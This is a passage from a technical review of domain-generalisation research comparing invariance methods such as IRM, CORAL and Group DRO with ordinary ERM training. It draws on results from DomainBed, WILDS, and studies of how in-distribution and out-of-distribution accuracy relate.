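The number of domains matters less if they hardly differ. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, varied the similarity of two training domains in a linear problem with five invariant and five spurious features. The invariant features have standard deviation $e$, which differs between domains. The label is the sum of the invariant features plus noise of variance 1, and each spurious feature is the label plus noise of standard deviation $e$.

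The correct rule gives each invariant feature a weight of 1 and each spurious feature a weight of 0. Yoshida and Slavakis measured the average squared difference from these weights, so a model that gave the invariant features no weight would have an error of 1 on them. The last column below shows this error calculated for ordinary least squares with unlimited data.

| Values of $e$ in training | IRMv1, invariant weights | IRMv1, spurious weights | Least squares, invariant weights |
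|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

IRMv1's errors grew as the domains became more alike. For the most different pair, the errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.84 over three runs. The average and standard deviation are consistent with two runs that almost recovered the correct weights and one that failed badly. For the middle pair, the average error was higher and the standard deviation was only 0.15, so probably no run succeeded.

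The similarity of the domains does not explain all of the error. If IRMv1 had simply had no effect on the most similar pair, it would have returned the least-squares solution, with errors of 0.92 on the invariant weights and 0.04 on the spurious ones. Its actual errors were much larger, so the penalty or its optimisation appears to have made the result worse than ordinary training.

Adding training domains without widening the range of $e$ did not help either. IRMv1's error on the invariant weights was 0.68 with $e$ equal to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The error was 0.99 with four values spread over the same range, although the standard deviation was 0.51, and 1.18 with five values between 0.1 and 0.5.

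Yoshida and Slavakis explain the weakness of IRMv1 with a bound on its penalty. If the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared slope that IRMv1 penalises in each domain is at most

$$2L\delta,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change as the predictions are scaled up or down. A steeper slope would allow a rescaling of the predictions to push the loss below zero, which is impossible. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low penalty whatever features the model uses. Similar domains make this more likely, because a rule based on spurious features can then have a low loss in all of them. A large network can also reach a low loss by memorising the training examples.

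Their remedy exaggerates the differences between the domains, so it helps only if there is already a usable difference between them. They compute a penalty for each domain, give extra weight to the domain with the largest penalty and may give the others negative weight. A variant penalises the variance of these penalties, much as V-REx penalises the variance of the risks. For the middle pair in the table, the first version reduced the error on the invariant weights from 0.80 to 0.22. For the most similar pair, it reduced the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is still about the error of a model that ignores the invariant features.

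### From built-in features to natural data

The same methods had very different effects on datasets with and without a built-in spurious feature. Yoshida and Slavakis trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Colored MNIST and a coloured version of the clothing images in FashionMNIST, and on PACS and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain.

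| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Extra weight on the largest penalty | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |
| Variance of the penalties | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

IRMv1 gained 34 and 46 points over ERM on the two coloured datasets, but lost 1.2 points on PACS and gained 0.7 on VLCS. Averaged over all four datasets, it appears about 20 points better than ERM, but this advantage comes entirely from the coloured datasets.

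One reason is that the datasets differ in their type of shift. The coloured datasets have a correlation shift, in which a familiar feature changes its relation to the label. PACS and VLCS mainly have a diversity shift, in which the new domain contains features that were absent from training. A model trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches may fail on a painting because its training data contained no brushwork, and removing a spurious feature would not help.

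The experimental settings differed too. Yoshida and Slavakis used an invariance weight of 1,000,000 on the coloured datasets and 1 on the others. For the coloured datasets, they also chose models using data from the test domain, which favours methods that sacrifice ID accuracy. For the others, they used data from the training domains. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of the type of shift. Nor does a weight that works on Colored MNIST indicate the right weight for photographs.

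Natural data also lack an equivalent of the greyscale network. Converting Colored MNIST to greyscale removes the spurious feature and leaves the digit intact, but no comparable operation exists for a microscope image, where the effects of staining and scanning may be mixed with signs of disease. Researchers can still measure the total loss of accuracy on such data, but cannot easily tell how much of it comes from lost information and how much from poor training.

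Galstyan and colleagues applied their breakdown of the shift gap to Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of 450,000 images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. They chose it partly because its designers kept label frequencies equal across hospitals, which removes one known cause of conflict between invariance and accuracy.

The pattern of errors differed from that on the coloured digits. In the models that performed well, the largest source of error was that the features no longer separated tumours from healthy tissue in the unseen hospitals. Models whose features matched better across hospitals did not have lower error. Even under ERM, the features came to match after the first few rounds of training, and how well they separated the classes in unseen hospitals then varied widely. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between the matching and the change in separation is unclear.

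The next experiment used fixed features from a network that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, and trained only the final layer. ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so fixing the features may not explain the lower error. On the same fixed features, IRM had an error of 8.1% and Group DRO 7.8%, so neither improved on ERM.

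## Benchmark comparisons on natural shifts

Invariance constraints raised accuracy by tens of points on coloured digits but made little difference on PACS, VLCS and Camelyon17. Two large benchmarks test whether this pattern is general. DomainBed, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compares many methods under identical conditions but reports only OOD accuracy. WILDS, from Koh and colleagues, also reports ID accuracy for several methods, so the loss of ID accuracy on natural data can be calculated.

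### DomainBed

Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and selection rules, so differences between their results did not necessarily come from the methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets with the same code. Two datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST (whose domains are rotation angles), are artificial. The others are PACS, VLCS, Office-Home (objects in four visual styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from four camera locations) and DomainNet (six styles, from photographs to quick drawings).

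"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest. For every algorithm and test domain, it trained a network with each of 20 random hyperparameter combinations and used a selection rule to choose one. It repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so its error bars include the variation from the random search. In total, it trained 45,900 networks.

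The table gives OOD accuracy averaged over the seven datasets under three selection rules. The first rule uses held-out examples from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and chooses the settings that work best on the omitted domains. The third uses examples from the test domain, which a real user would not have.

| Method | ID validation | Leave one training domain out | Test-domain validation |
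|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Domain-adversarial within classes | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Mixup (blends examples from two domains) | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG (simulates domain shifts in training) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |

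No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. With in-distribution validation, CORAL had the largest lead, at 0.2 points. IRM averaged 1.0 point below ERM, mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. It beat ERM by 0.7 points on both VLCS and Terra Incognita.

ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that competing methods might improve with the same techniques. Some of the advantages reported in earlier papers may therefore have come from weak baselines.

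Sener and Koltun (2023) used the benchmark's code in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* and reported slightly different averages: 66.6% for ERM, 67.5% for CORAL and 65.6% for V-REx. CORAL's lead over ERM is larger there but still below one percentage point.

A tie does not reveal whether the constraints failed or whether little improvement was possible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this question themselves, since nobody knows the highest OOD accuracy attainable on these datasets. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) offers a theoretical reason why ERM might be hard to beat. Suppose the domains are random draws from a population, with $n$ training domains and $m$ examples from each. For typical model classes, the difference between ERM's expected error and that of the best model in the class then shrinks at the rate

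$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

No constrained method that chooses from the same class can have a larger advantage. Ignoring constants, the second term is 0.06 for the 243 training cameras in WILDS but 0.58 for the three training domains in a PACS split. The result may therefore help to explain ties on datasets with many domains, but it does little to explain those on DomainBed. It also concerns average error over the population, so ERM can still do badly in an unusual domain.

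### How selection by ID accuracy can undo a constraint

On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on how models were selected. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with in-distribution validation, compared with 70.2% and 58.5% with test-domain validation.

The scores near 52% are averages over three splits, because each of the three domains serves once as the test domain. When the test domain is the one with the reversed colours, the rule with the highest ID accuracy follows colour and scores 10%. When either of the other domains is the test domain, the reversed domain is part of the training data, and colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the training examples. The best rule then reads the digit and scores 75%. A model with the highest possible ID accuracy in every split would therefore average

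$$\frac{10 + 75 + 75}{3} \approx 53.3\%,$$

which is close to what both methods achieved.

The selection rule is harmful in the first of these splits because it rejects any of the 20 candidates for which the constraint works. Those candidates have lower ID accuracy than the ones that rely on colour.

Switching to test-domain validation also improved ERM, by 6.5 points, so the constraint does not account for all of IRM's improvement. Some settings evidently make ordinary training rely less on colour. IRM still leads ERM by 11.7 points.

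Leaving out a training domain did not solve the problem, as IRM scored 36.3% and ERM 34.2%. Each Colored MNIST split has only two training domains, so with one left out, every trial network trains on a single domain. The IRM constraint rules out nothing when there is only one domain, and the trials cannot show which invariance weight would work with two.

With test-domain validation, average accuracy on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST is 69.0% for IRM, 70.7% for ERM and 71.0% for CORAL. Both constraints therefore give little or no advantage over ERM on these datasets even when the test domain is used for selection, so selection by ID accuracy does not explain IRM's results there.

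Koh and colleagues measured the effect of model selection on ERM alone by comparing the settings that did best on the training domains with those that did best on a separate group of unseen domains. On Camelyon17, the first choice gave 98.7% ID accuracy and 65.8% at the test hospital, and the second gave 93.2% and 70.3%. Changing the selection rule thus lowered ID accuracy by 5.5 points and raised OOD accuracy by 4.5 points, without any invariance constraint. On the four other datasets scored in percentage points, the choice changed ID scores by at most 0.6 points and OOD scores by at most 1.2.

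These results favour selection on unseen domains, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that selecting by ID accuracy worked better than selecting on a left-out training domain. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. Most WILDS datasets have many domains, while those in DomainBed have a few that differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs. Much of the DomainBed difference also comes from Colored MNIST. With the leave-one-out rule, ERM's average is 3.2 points lower across all seven datasets, but 0.8 points lower when Colored MNIST is excluded.

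### The accuracy cost on WILDS

Koh and colleagues trained CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on most of their datasets and reported in-distribution scores for each method on three of them. Sener and Koltun compiled in-distribution scores for several others.

In RxRx1, the model has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received, and the domains are experimental batches. In FMoW, the model predicts land use from satellite images, and in PovertyMap it predicts wealth from them. In Py150, the model completes Python code, and the domains are code repositories. The Amazon dataset contains product reviews, and its domains are the reviewers.

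In the table, the first number for each method is the drop in accuracy relative to ERM, calculated from the published ID scores, and the second is the OOD gain. A negative drop means the method had a higher ID score than ERM.

| Dataset and measure | ERM: ID / OOD | CORAL: cost / gain | IRM: cost / gain | Group DRO: cost / gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 / 31.0 | 3.5 / +1.8 | 24.6 / −15.9 | 9.5 / −7.1 |
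| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 / 70.3 | −2.2 / −10.8 | 1.6 / −6.1 | −0.5 / −1.9 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 35.9 / 29.9 | 1.9 / −1.5 | 26.0 / −21.7 | 7.8 / −6.9 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 58.3 / 32.3 | 3.3 / −0.6 | 2.3 / −2.3 | 0.5 / −1.5 |
| Amazon, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 57.3 / 53.8 | 2.2 / −0.9 | 2.6 / −1.4 | 1.5 / −0.5 |
| Py150, accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 / 67.9 | 4.8 / −2.0 | 8.1 / −3.6 | 4.6 / −2.0 |
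| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.57 / 0.45 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.00 / −0.02 | 0.03 / −0.06 |

The in-distribution score fell in 17 of the 21 comparisons, while the out-of-distribution score rose in only one, CORAL on iWildCam. The methods usually lowered both scores instead of raising one and lowering the other.

CORAL never scored 5 or more points below ERM on ID data, whereas IRM lost about half of ERM's score on iWildCam and almost three quarters on RxRx1. The smaller differences are uncertain. On iWildCam, CORAL's ID score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs, as large as its measured drop from ERM's score. On Camelyon17, the standard deviations over ten runs were 5.2 points for ERM and 3.6 for CORAL, so CORAL's apparent ID advantage of 2.2 points may be due to chance.

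CORAL's loss of 10.8 points at the Camelyon17 test hospital is too large to attribute to the same variation. Lower ID accuracy cannot explain it either, because CORAL lost no ID accuracy. CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM at the hospital that Koh and colleagues used for model selection (86.2% against 84.9%), so the results there did not predict its failure at the test hospital.

Results on iWildCam also depend on the measure. The benchmark is scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Group DRO lost 7.1 points OOD on this score, but on plain accuracy it gained 1.1 points OOD and lost 4.1 in-distribution. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, so a model can improve its plain accuracy while getting worse at recognising rare species.

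### Possible sources of the losses

Much of the loss probably comes from how the penalties were estimated and optimised during training. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM did badly on iWildCam because the usual estimate of its penalty can be biased when domains are small. Each camera in iWildCam is a domain, and the number of images per camera ranged from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

Small domains are an even greater problem on OGB-MolPCBA, where the task is to predict the biological activity of molecules. Its domains are molecular scaffolds, and the training scaffolds contain 7.8 molecules on average. The network has 300 features, but a covariance matrix that CORAL estimates from eight molecules captures at most seven independent directions of variation. This may be why CORAL's average precision on unseen scaffolds was 17.9%, against 27.2% for ERM. Sener and Koltun list an ID score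 for this dataset, but Koh and colleagues measured it on a validation set of unseen scaffolds, so it cannot be used to calculate the loss in training-distribution accuracy.

The implementations of CORAL and IRM also sample every domain equally often, regardless of its size. They therefore minimise a reweighted training error plus the penalty, and the reweighting may account for part of the drop in in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Reweighting alone can have a large effect. When Koh and colleagues gave every species in iWildCam equal weight and used no penalty, ID macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 42.2, a larger drop than CORAL's.

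Tuning also favoured ERM, because Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They then tried three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM, all above zero. On Camelyon17 they selected the smallest of these weights for both methods, so a still smaller one might have done better.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable because the variation between domains overlaps with the signal. In RxRx1, the clearest case, a batch with a more concentrated growth medium may contain more cells, but a genetic treatment that activates growth genes has the same effect. Koh and colleagues conclude that such batch effects often cannot be separated from the biological signal. A constraint that removes all traces of the batch would therefore also remove information about the treatment. The benchmark does not show how much of CORAL's 1.9-point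 loss comes from this overlap. The batches also contain different cell types, which Koh and colleagues describe as a further difficulty for methods that treat all domains alike.

### Language models and the CivilComments exception

On the table's text and code datasets, the constraints lowered training-distribution accuracy by 1.5 to 2.6 points for Amazon reviews and by 4.6 to 8.1 points for Py150 code completion. The drop may be larger for code because programmers reuse class and method names within a repository. A model that learns these habits can predict names better in familiar repositories, and a constraint against repository-specific patterns would remove that advantage. This would not explain why accuracy also fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points in new repositories.

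CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Its domains are demographic groups, and the measure is worst-group accuracy. ERM scored 56.0%, CORAL 65.6%, IRM 66.3% and Group DRO 70.0%. This is the only WILDS dataset where all three methods clearly improved on ERM.

The improvement does not show that invariance works on natural data. All the groups in the test data also occur in the training data, in different proportions, so the task requires better performance on a known minority, not generalisation to new domains. Group DRO is designed for this task, and Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to an implementation that samples minority groups more often. Even Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%. Measuring any loss of training-distribution accuracy would require each method's average accuracy, not just these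 worst-group figures.

### Penalties that may not raise the training error

Sener and Koltun argue that constrained methods often do badly because training gives up more accuracy than the constraint requires. A penalty is meant to narrow the shift gap, but accuracy in a new domain still falls if in-distribution accuracy drops by more than the gap narrows.

CORAL had a smaller shift gap than ERM on seven of nine WILDS datasets, but ERM had the higher OOD score on seven of the nine. The smaller gaps are weak evidence of a benefit. On RxRx1, the gap was 6.0 points for ERM and 1.7 for IRM, but IRM's gap was smaller because its accuracy was low both in distribution and on new batches. Both models kept about 83% of their ID accuracy on new batches.

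Their remedy reverses the priority of the two goals. It minimises the penalty only among models that already minimise the training error:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} R_{\text{train}}(\theta').$$

This leaves room for a choice because a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, some of which depend on the domain less than others. Since nobody can find the exact minimum for a deep network, Sener and Koltun restrict each training step instead. At step $t$, the update $G_t$ may differ from the ERM gradient by at most a limit that shrinks over time:

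$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_t - \nabla R_{\text{train}}(\theta_t) \rVert \le \frac{D}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

Within this limit, the method uses the update that most reduces the penalty. The penalty affects training considerably at first, but the last steps are almost pure ERM. To keep the calculation manageable, the algorithm takes the size of each update from ERM and determines only whether a weight should increase or decrease. Sener and Koltun prove that updates within the limit lead to a point where the gradient of the training risk is zero. This does not guarantee the lowest possible training error or high accuracy on new examples.

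The next table shows the results with CORAL's penalty. The FMoW baselines differ slightly from those above.

| Dataset | ID: CORAL | ID: with remedy | ID: ERM | OOD: CORAL | OOD: with remedy | OOD: ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.5 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 55.0 | 56.0 | 58.3 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Amazon | 55.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
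| Py150 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The remedy eliminated CORAL's accuracy loss on iWildCam and Py150. It reduced the loss from 2.2 to 0.7 points on Amazon and from 3.3 to 2.3 on FMoW. Much of the loss on these four datasets was therefore unnecessary. On OGB-MolPCBA, the remedy raised CORAL's OOD score from 17.9 to 25.8, still below ERM's 27.2. CORAL with the remedy had a higher OOD score than ERM on five of the seven datasets. Sener and Koltun count six, but in their own figures it is 0.1 points behind ERM on Amazon.

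The largest improvement does not fit Sener and Koltun's explanation. On Camelyon17, CORAL's OOD accuracy rose by 15.7 points while its ID accuracy rose by only 0.1, so CORAL had no lost ID accuracy to recover. Different training settings may have contributed, since Sener and Koltun used a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 60 images, while Koh and colleagues used 0.001 and 32.

On DomainBed, the remedy raised CORAL's average accuracy from 67.5% to 68.2% and V-REx's from 65.6% to 67.7%. ERM averaged 66.6%. More than half of V-REx's gain came from DomainNet, where its accuracy rose from 33.6% to 41.8%, slightly above ERM's 40.9%. V-REx's low original accuracy on DomainNet was largely due to a failure of training.

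Sener and Koltun acknowledge that their approach makes no sense when good performance on the training domains conflicts with good performance on new ones, as it does when the training data contain a strong spurious feature. They assume that their benchmarks are free of this conflict, since one model could in principle handle all the domains of a dataset. Colored MNIST is an exception. Their approach raised accuracy there only from 51.5% to 52.5% for CORAL and from 51.8% to 52.7% for V-REx. Both results are just below 53.3%, the average for models with the highest possible ID accuracy. The approach can remove an avoidable loss of ID accuracy, but it rules out giving up ID accuracy to gain OOD accuracy, which this dataset requires.

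The method also takes more computation, because it needs a separate gradient for each domain in a batch. One pass through the Camelyon17 training data took 72 minutes instead of 19. Sener and Koltun trained for fewer passes to keep the total time equal, and suggest that the shorter training may explain the remaining deficit on OGB-MolPCBA.

### Results from 2026

New papers continue to claim improvements over ERM. *DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) penalises network weights whose influence on the output differs between training domains, and reports an average OOD accuracy of 66.7% on benchmarks that include PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. ERM averaged 63.8% on these five in the first release of DomainBed. The two figures come from different studies, so the 2.9-point difference may partly reflect differences in training set-up. An OOD average also does not show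 how much ID accuracy a method lost.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, argue that ERM is insufficient because it controls only part of the error in a new domain. They prove that the risk in a new domain $i$ satisfies

$$R_i \le R_{-i} + \sum_c |\pi_i(c) - \pi_{-i}(c)|\, R_{-i,c} + L \sum_c \pi_i(c)\, W_1(P_{i,c}, P_{-i,c}).$$

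Here $-i$ stands for the mixture of training domains, $\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$, and $R_{-i,c}$ is the training-domain risk on that class. $W_1$ is the distance between the features of class $c$ in the new domain and in the training domains, and $L$ is an upper limit on how quickly the loss changes with the features.

The bound supports matching features within classes, but it also shows why losing in-distribution accuracy is harmful. Higher risk on the training domains increases the first term, and it also increases the second whenever the class proportions differ.

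Yeom and colleagues next link the third term to the penalty they train with, but this step is weaker. They bound the distance between the features by the penalty plus two other quantities, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. Two distributions in that space can never be further apart than its diameter, so the bound would hold even if the penalty had no effect. Support for the method therefore comes from its experiments, in which they report state-of-the-art results.

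In *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) extended DomainBed to speech. The model must identify which language a person is speaking, and the domains are recording conditions. Their first experiment used four languages and four conditions: clean speech, background conversation, wind noise and distortion from an overloaded signal. They held out each condition in turn and fine-tuned a pretrained speech model on the other three.

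ERM and MMD both averaged 85.8% accuracy on the unseen condition, and domain-adversarial training averaged 86.4%. Although their averages matched, MMD was 2.3 points better than ERM on distorted speech and 3.5 points worse on wind. Choosing settings on the test condition improved accuracy little, unlike on Colored MNIST.

Training on several conditions helped more than the constraints did. With the same total of 4,500 recordings, models trained on one condition averaged 83.5% on unseen conditions, 2.3 points less than ERM with three conditions. On background conversation, however, the single-condition models did better, averaging 82.9% compared with 81.8% for ERM with three conditions.

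The second experiment used a much larger model and 126 languages, and measured both ID and OOD accuracy. The training conditions were clean speech, distortion and, judging by the accuracies, background conversation, although the paper's text has wind instead. The unseen conditions were wind, a low-bitrate speech codec and everyday background noise. The table averages accuracy over the three conditions in each group for two collections of recordings, FLEURS and VoxLingua107.

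| Test recordings | ERM: ID / OOD | MMD: cost / gain | Domain-adversarial: cost / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 92.1% / 84.3% | 0.0 / +0.4 | −0.1 / 0.0 |
| VoxLingua107 | 91.2% / 83.4% | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.9 / −1.2 |

Training-distribution accuracy falls by less than one point, far less than in most of the WILDS results, and there is almost no OOD gain. Derrida and colleagues took the constraint settings from the smaller experiment, so the penalties may have been too weak to have much effect on the larger model. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of this size could be chance.

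The constraints left much of the accuracy lost to the codec unrecovered. On FLEURS, ERM identified 68.7% of the codec recordings correctly and MMD 70.1%, while a model trained on speech that had passed through the codec reached 92.2%.

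## Studies of many trained models: do ID and OOD accuracy rise together?

Benchmarks usually compare a handful of methods with ERM, but other researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same data to see whether those with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. If they do, a constraint that lowers ID accuracy would seem a poor way to improve a model on new domains. Some loss of ID accuracy may be worth accepting, though, if the best models on the training domains are not the best on other domains.

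### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one distribution and tested each on held-out examples from that distribution and on a shifted test set. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. They tested more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest neighbours and random forests to large convolutional networks.

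They rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale the points often lay close to a straight line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b.$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

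| Training data | OOD test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
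| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training on as little as 1% of the data, stopping early or changing the regularisation moved models along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, but not off it.

Models that fall on a straight line can still have different accuracies on the two test sets. On a hypothetical line with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, models with ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% have OOD accuracies of 78.3%, 87.4% and 96.6%. The shift gap shrinks from 11.7 points to 2.4 although no model has an invariance constraint, so a smaller gap may only mean that a model is better in general.

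Classical theory does not predict this regularity. Its guarantees bound the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, so they allow almost any OOD accuracy when the shift is large. Miller and colleagues conclude that improving ID accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy on the shifts where they found a linear trend. They add that nobody yet knows whether this is the only or the best way to improve OOD accuracy.

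Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. The linear trend also failed to hold when they added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. They use a simple Gaussian model to attribute that exception to a change in the covariance of the data.

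### A mixed picture without a falling line

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on many datasets, varying the architecture and the data augmentation, among other choices. Their scatter plots were less uniform. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, sort them into four patterns:

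- a rising line, which they associate with mild shifts;
- a vertical line, where models with similar ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy;
- a horizontal line, where every model does badly on the new data;
- no clear trend.

Wenzel and colleagues wrote that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness", and advised practitioners who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on reducing ID error.

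Teney and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation for why ID and OOD accuracy rise together. A more accurate model stays ahead on the new data if each example is about as likely to occur there as in the old data, and if the model rarely fails on an example that a less accurate one gets right. The explanation assumes a mild shift, so it gives no reason to expect the two accuracies to rise together when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses.

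### Falling patterns on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues suspected that OOD accuracy sometimes falls as ID accuracy rises, and that earlier studies had missed this. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer from a random start with ERM. Using ten new seeds and training lengths of 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), they trained 100 classifiers per network, or 1,000 in total.

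They also trained classifiers that had to differ from one another. In each run, 24 linear classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_{24}$ received the same frozen features $h$ and minimised

$$L_{\text{label}} + 10 \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ shows which features the classifier's strongest output responds to. The second term grows when two classifiers respond to the same features, so training encourages them to respond to different ones. This method produced 24,000 more models.

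Among ERM classifiers retrained on the same network, the seed made little difference. When the number of epochs varied, however, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose on nearly every network. The effect was small. Close-up plots for the validation hospital span only about two or three points of accuracy on each axis.

The classifiers trained to differ covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, from about 70% upwards. Across this range, OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell. Teney and colleagues interpret the peak as the point after which a model overfits to the training hospitals. The pattern was clearer on some networks than on others, and even this method produced no classifiers in large parts of the range.

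Teney and colleagues replotted some of their own results to explain why Wenzel and colleagues did not see this trend. They kept only the ERM classifiers trained for 10 epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, where the points formed a vertical line. The networks differ from one another far more than a classifier changes during training. The plots of OOD accuracy run from 55% to 80% for most networks, but from 65% to 90% for one and from 45% to 70% for two. Pooling the networks therefore hid the trend within each network.

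Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies sampled too narrow a range of models. Different architectures often learn similar features, so adding architectures adds less variety than one might expect. Choosing models by ID accuracy narrows the range further. Their example is a 2023 benchmark by Lynch and colleagues, who tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation in either direction. All the methods had reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy, which left almost no variation in which a correlation could appear.

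### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other datasets without the method that forces classifiers to differ. They used ERM and standard variants, such as balancing the classes, with 10 seeds each on most datasets, and measured ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch.

| Dataset | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints, 172 subject categories | Accuracy in a different period | Clear trade-off within and between methods |
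| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Pronounced when the whole network was fine-tuned, minimal when only the last layer was trained |
| Yearbook portraits, classified by sex | Accuracy in a different period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmission | Ranking accuracy in a different period | Mostly rising |

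They count inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, but these patterns differ greatly in strength, and two of the four use worst-group accuracy, which measures performance on known minority groups rather than new domains. Only the preprints and, weakly, the yearbooks add to Camelyon17's evidence about data from new sources or periods.

The supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* includes replies to reviewers' objections. One objection was that the finding is unsurprising, since few people would deny that focusing only on ID accuracy can miss the best OOD model. Teney and colleagues reply that published advice recommends this focus. To the objection that earlier papers had never claimed the correlation was universal, they reply that the experiments indeed support no such claim, but that later work takes the correlation for granted.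 Researchers who rely on that assumption to discard models with lower ID accuracy cannot discover that it is wrong.

The reviewers also asked why the experiments included no domain generalisation methods. Teney and colleagues answer that a trade-off depends mostly on the data and the available models, regardless of the algorithm used to search among them. This is a fair answer to whether better OOD models exist at lower ID accuracy, but it leaves open whether an invariance constraint would find them.

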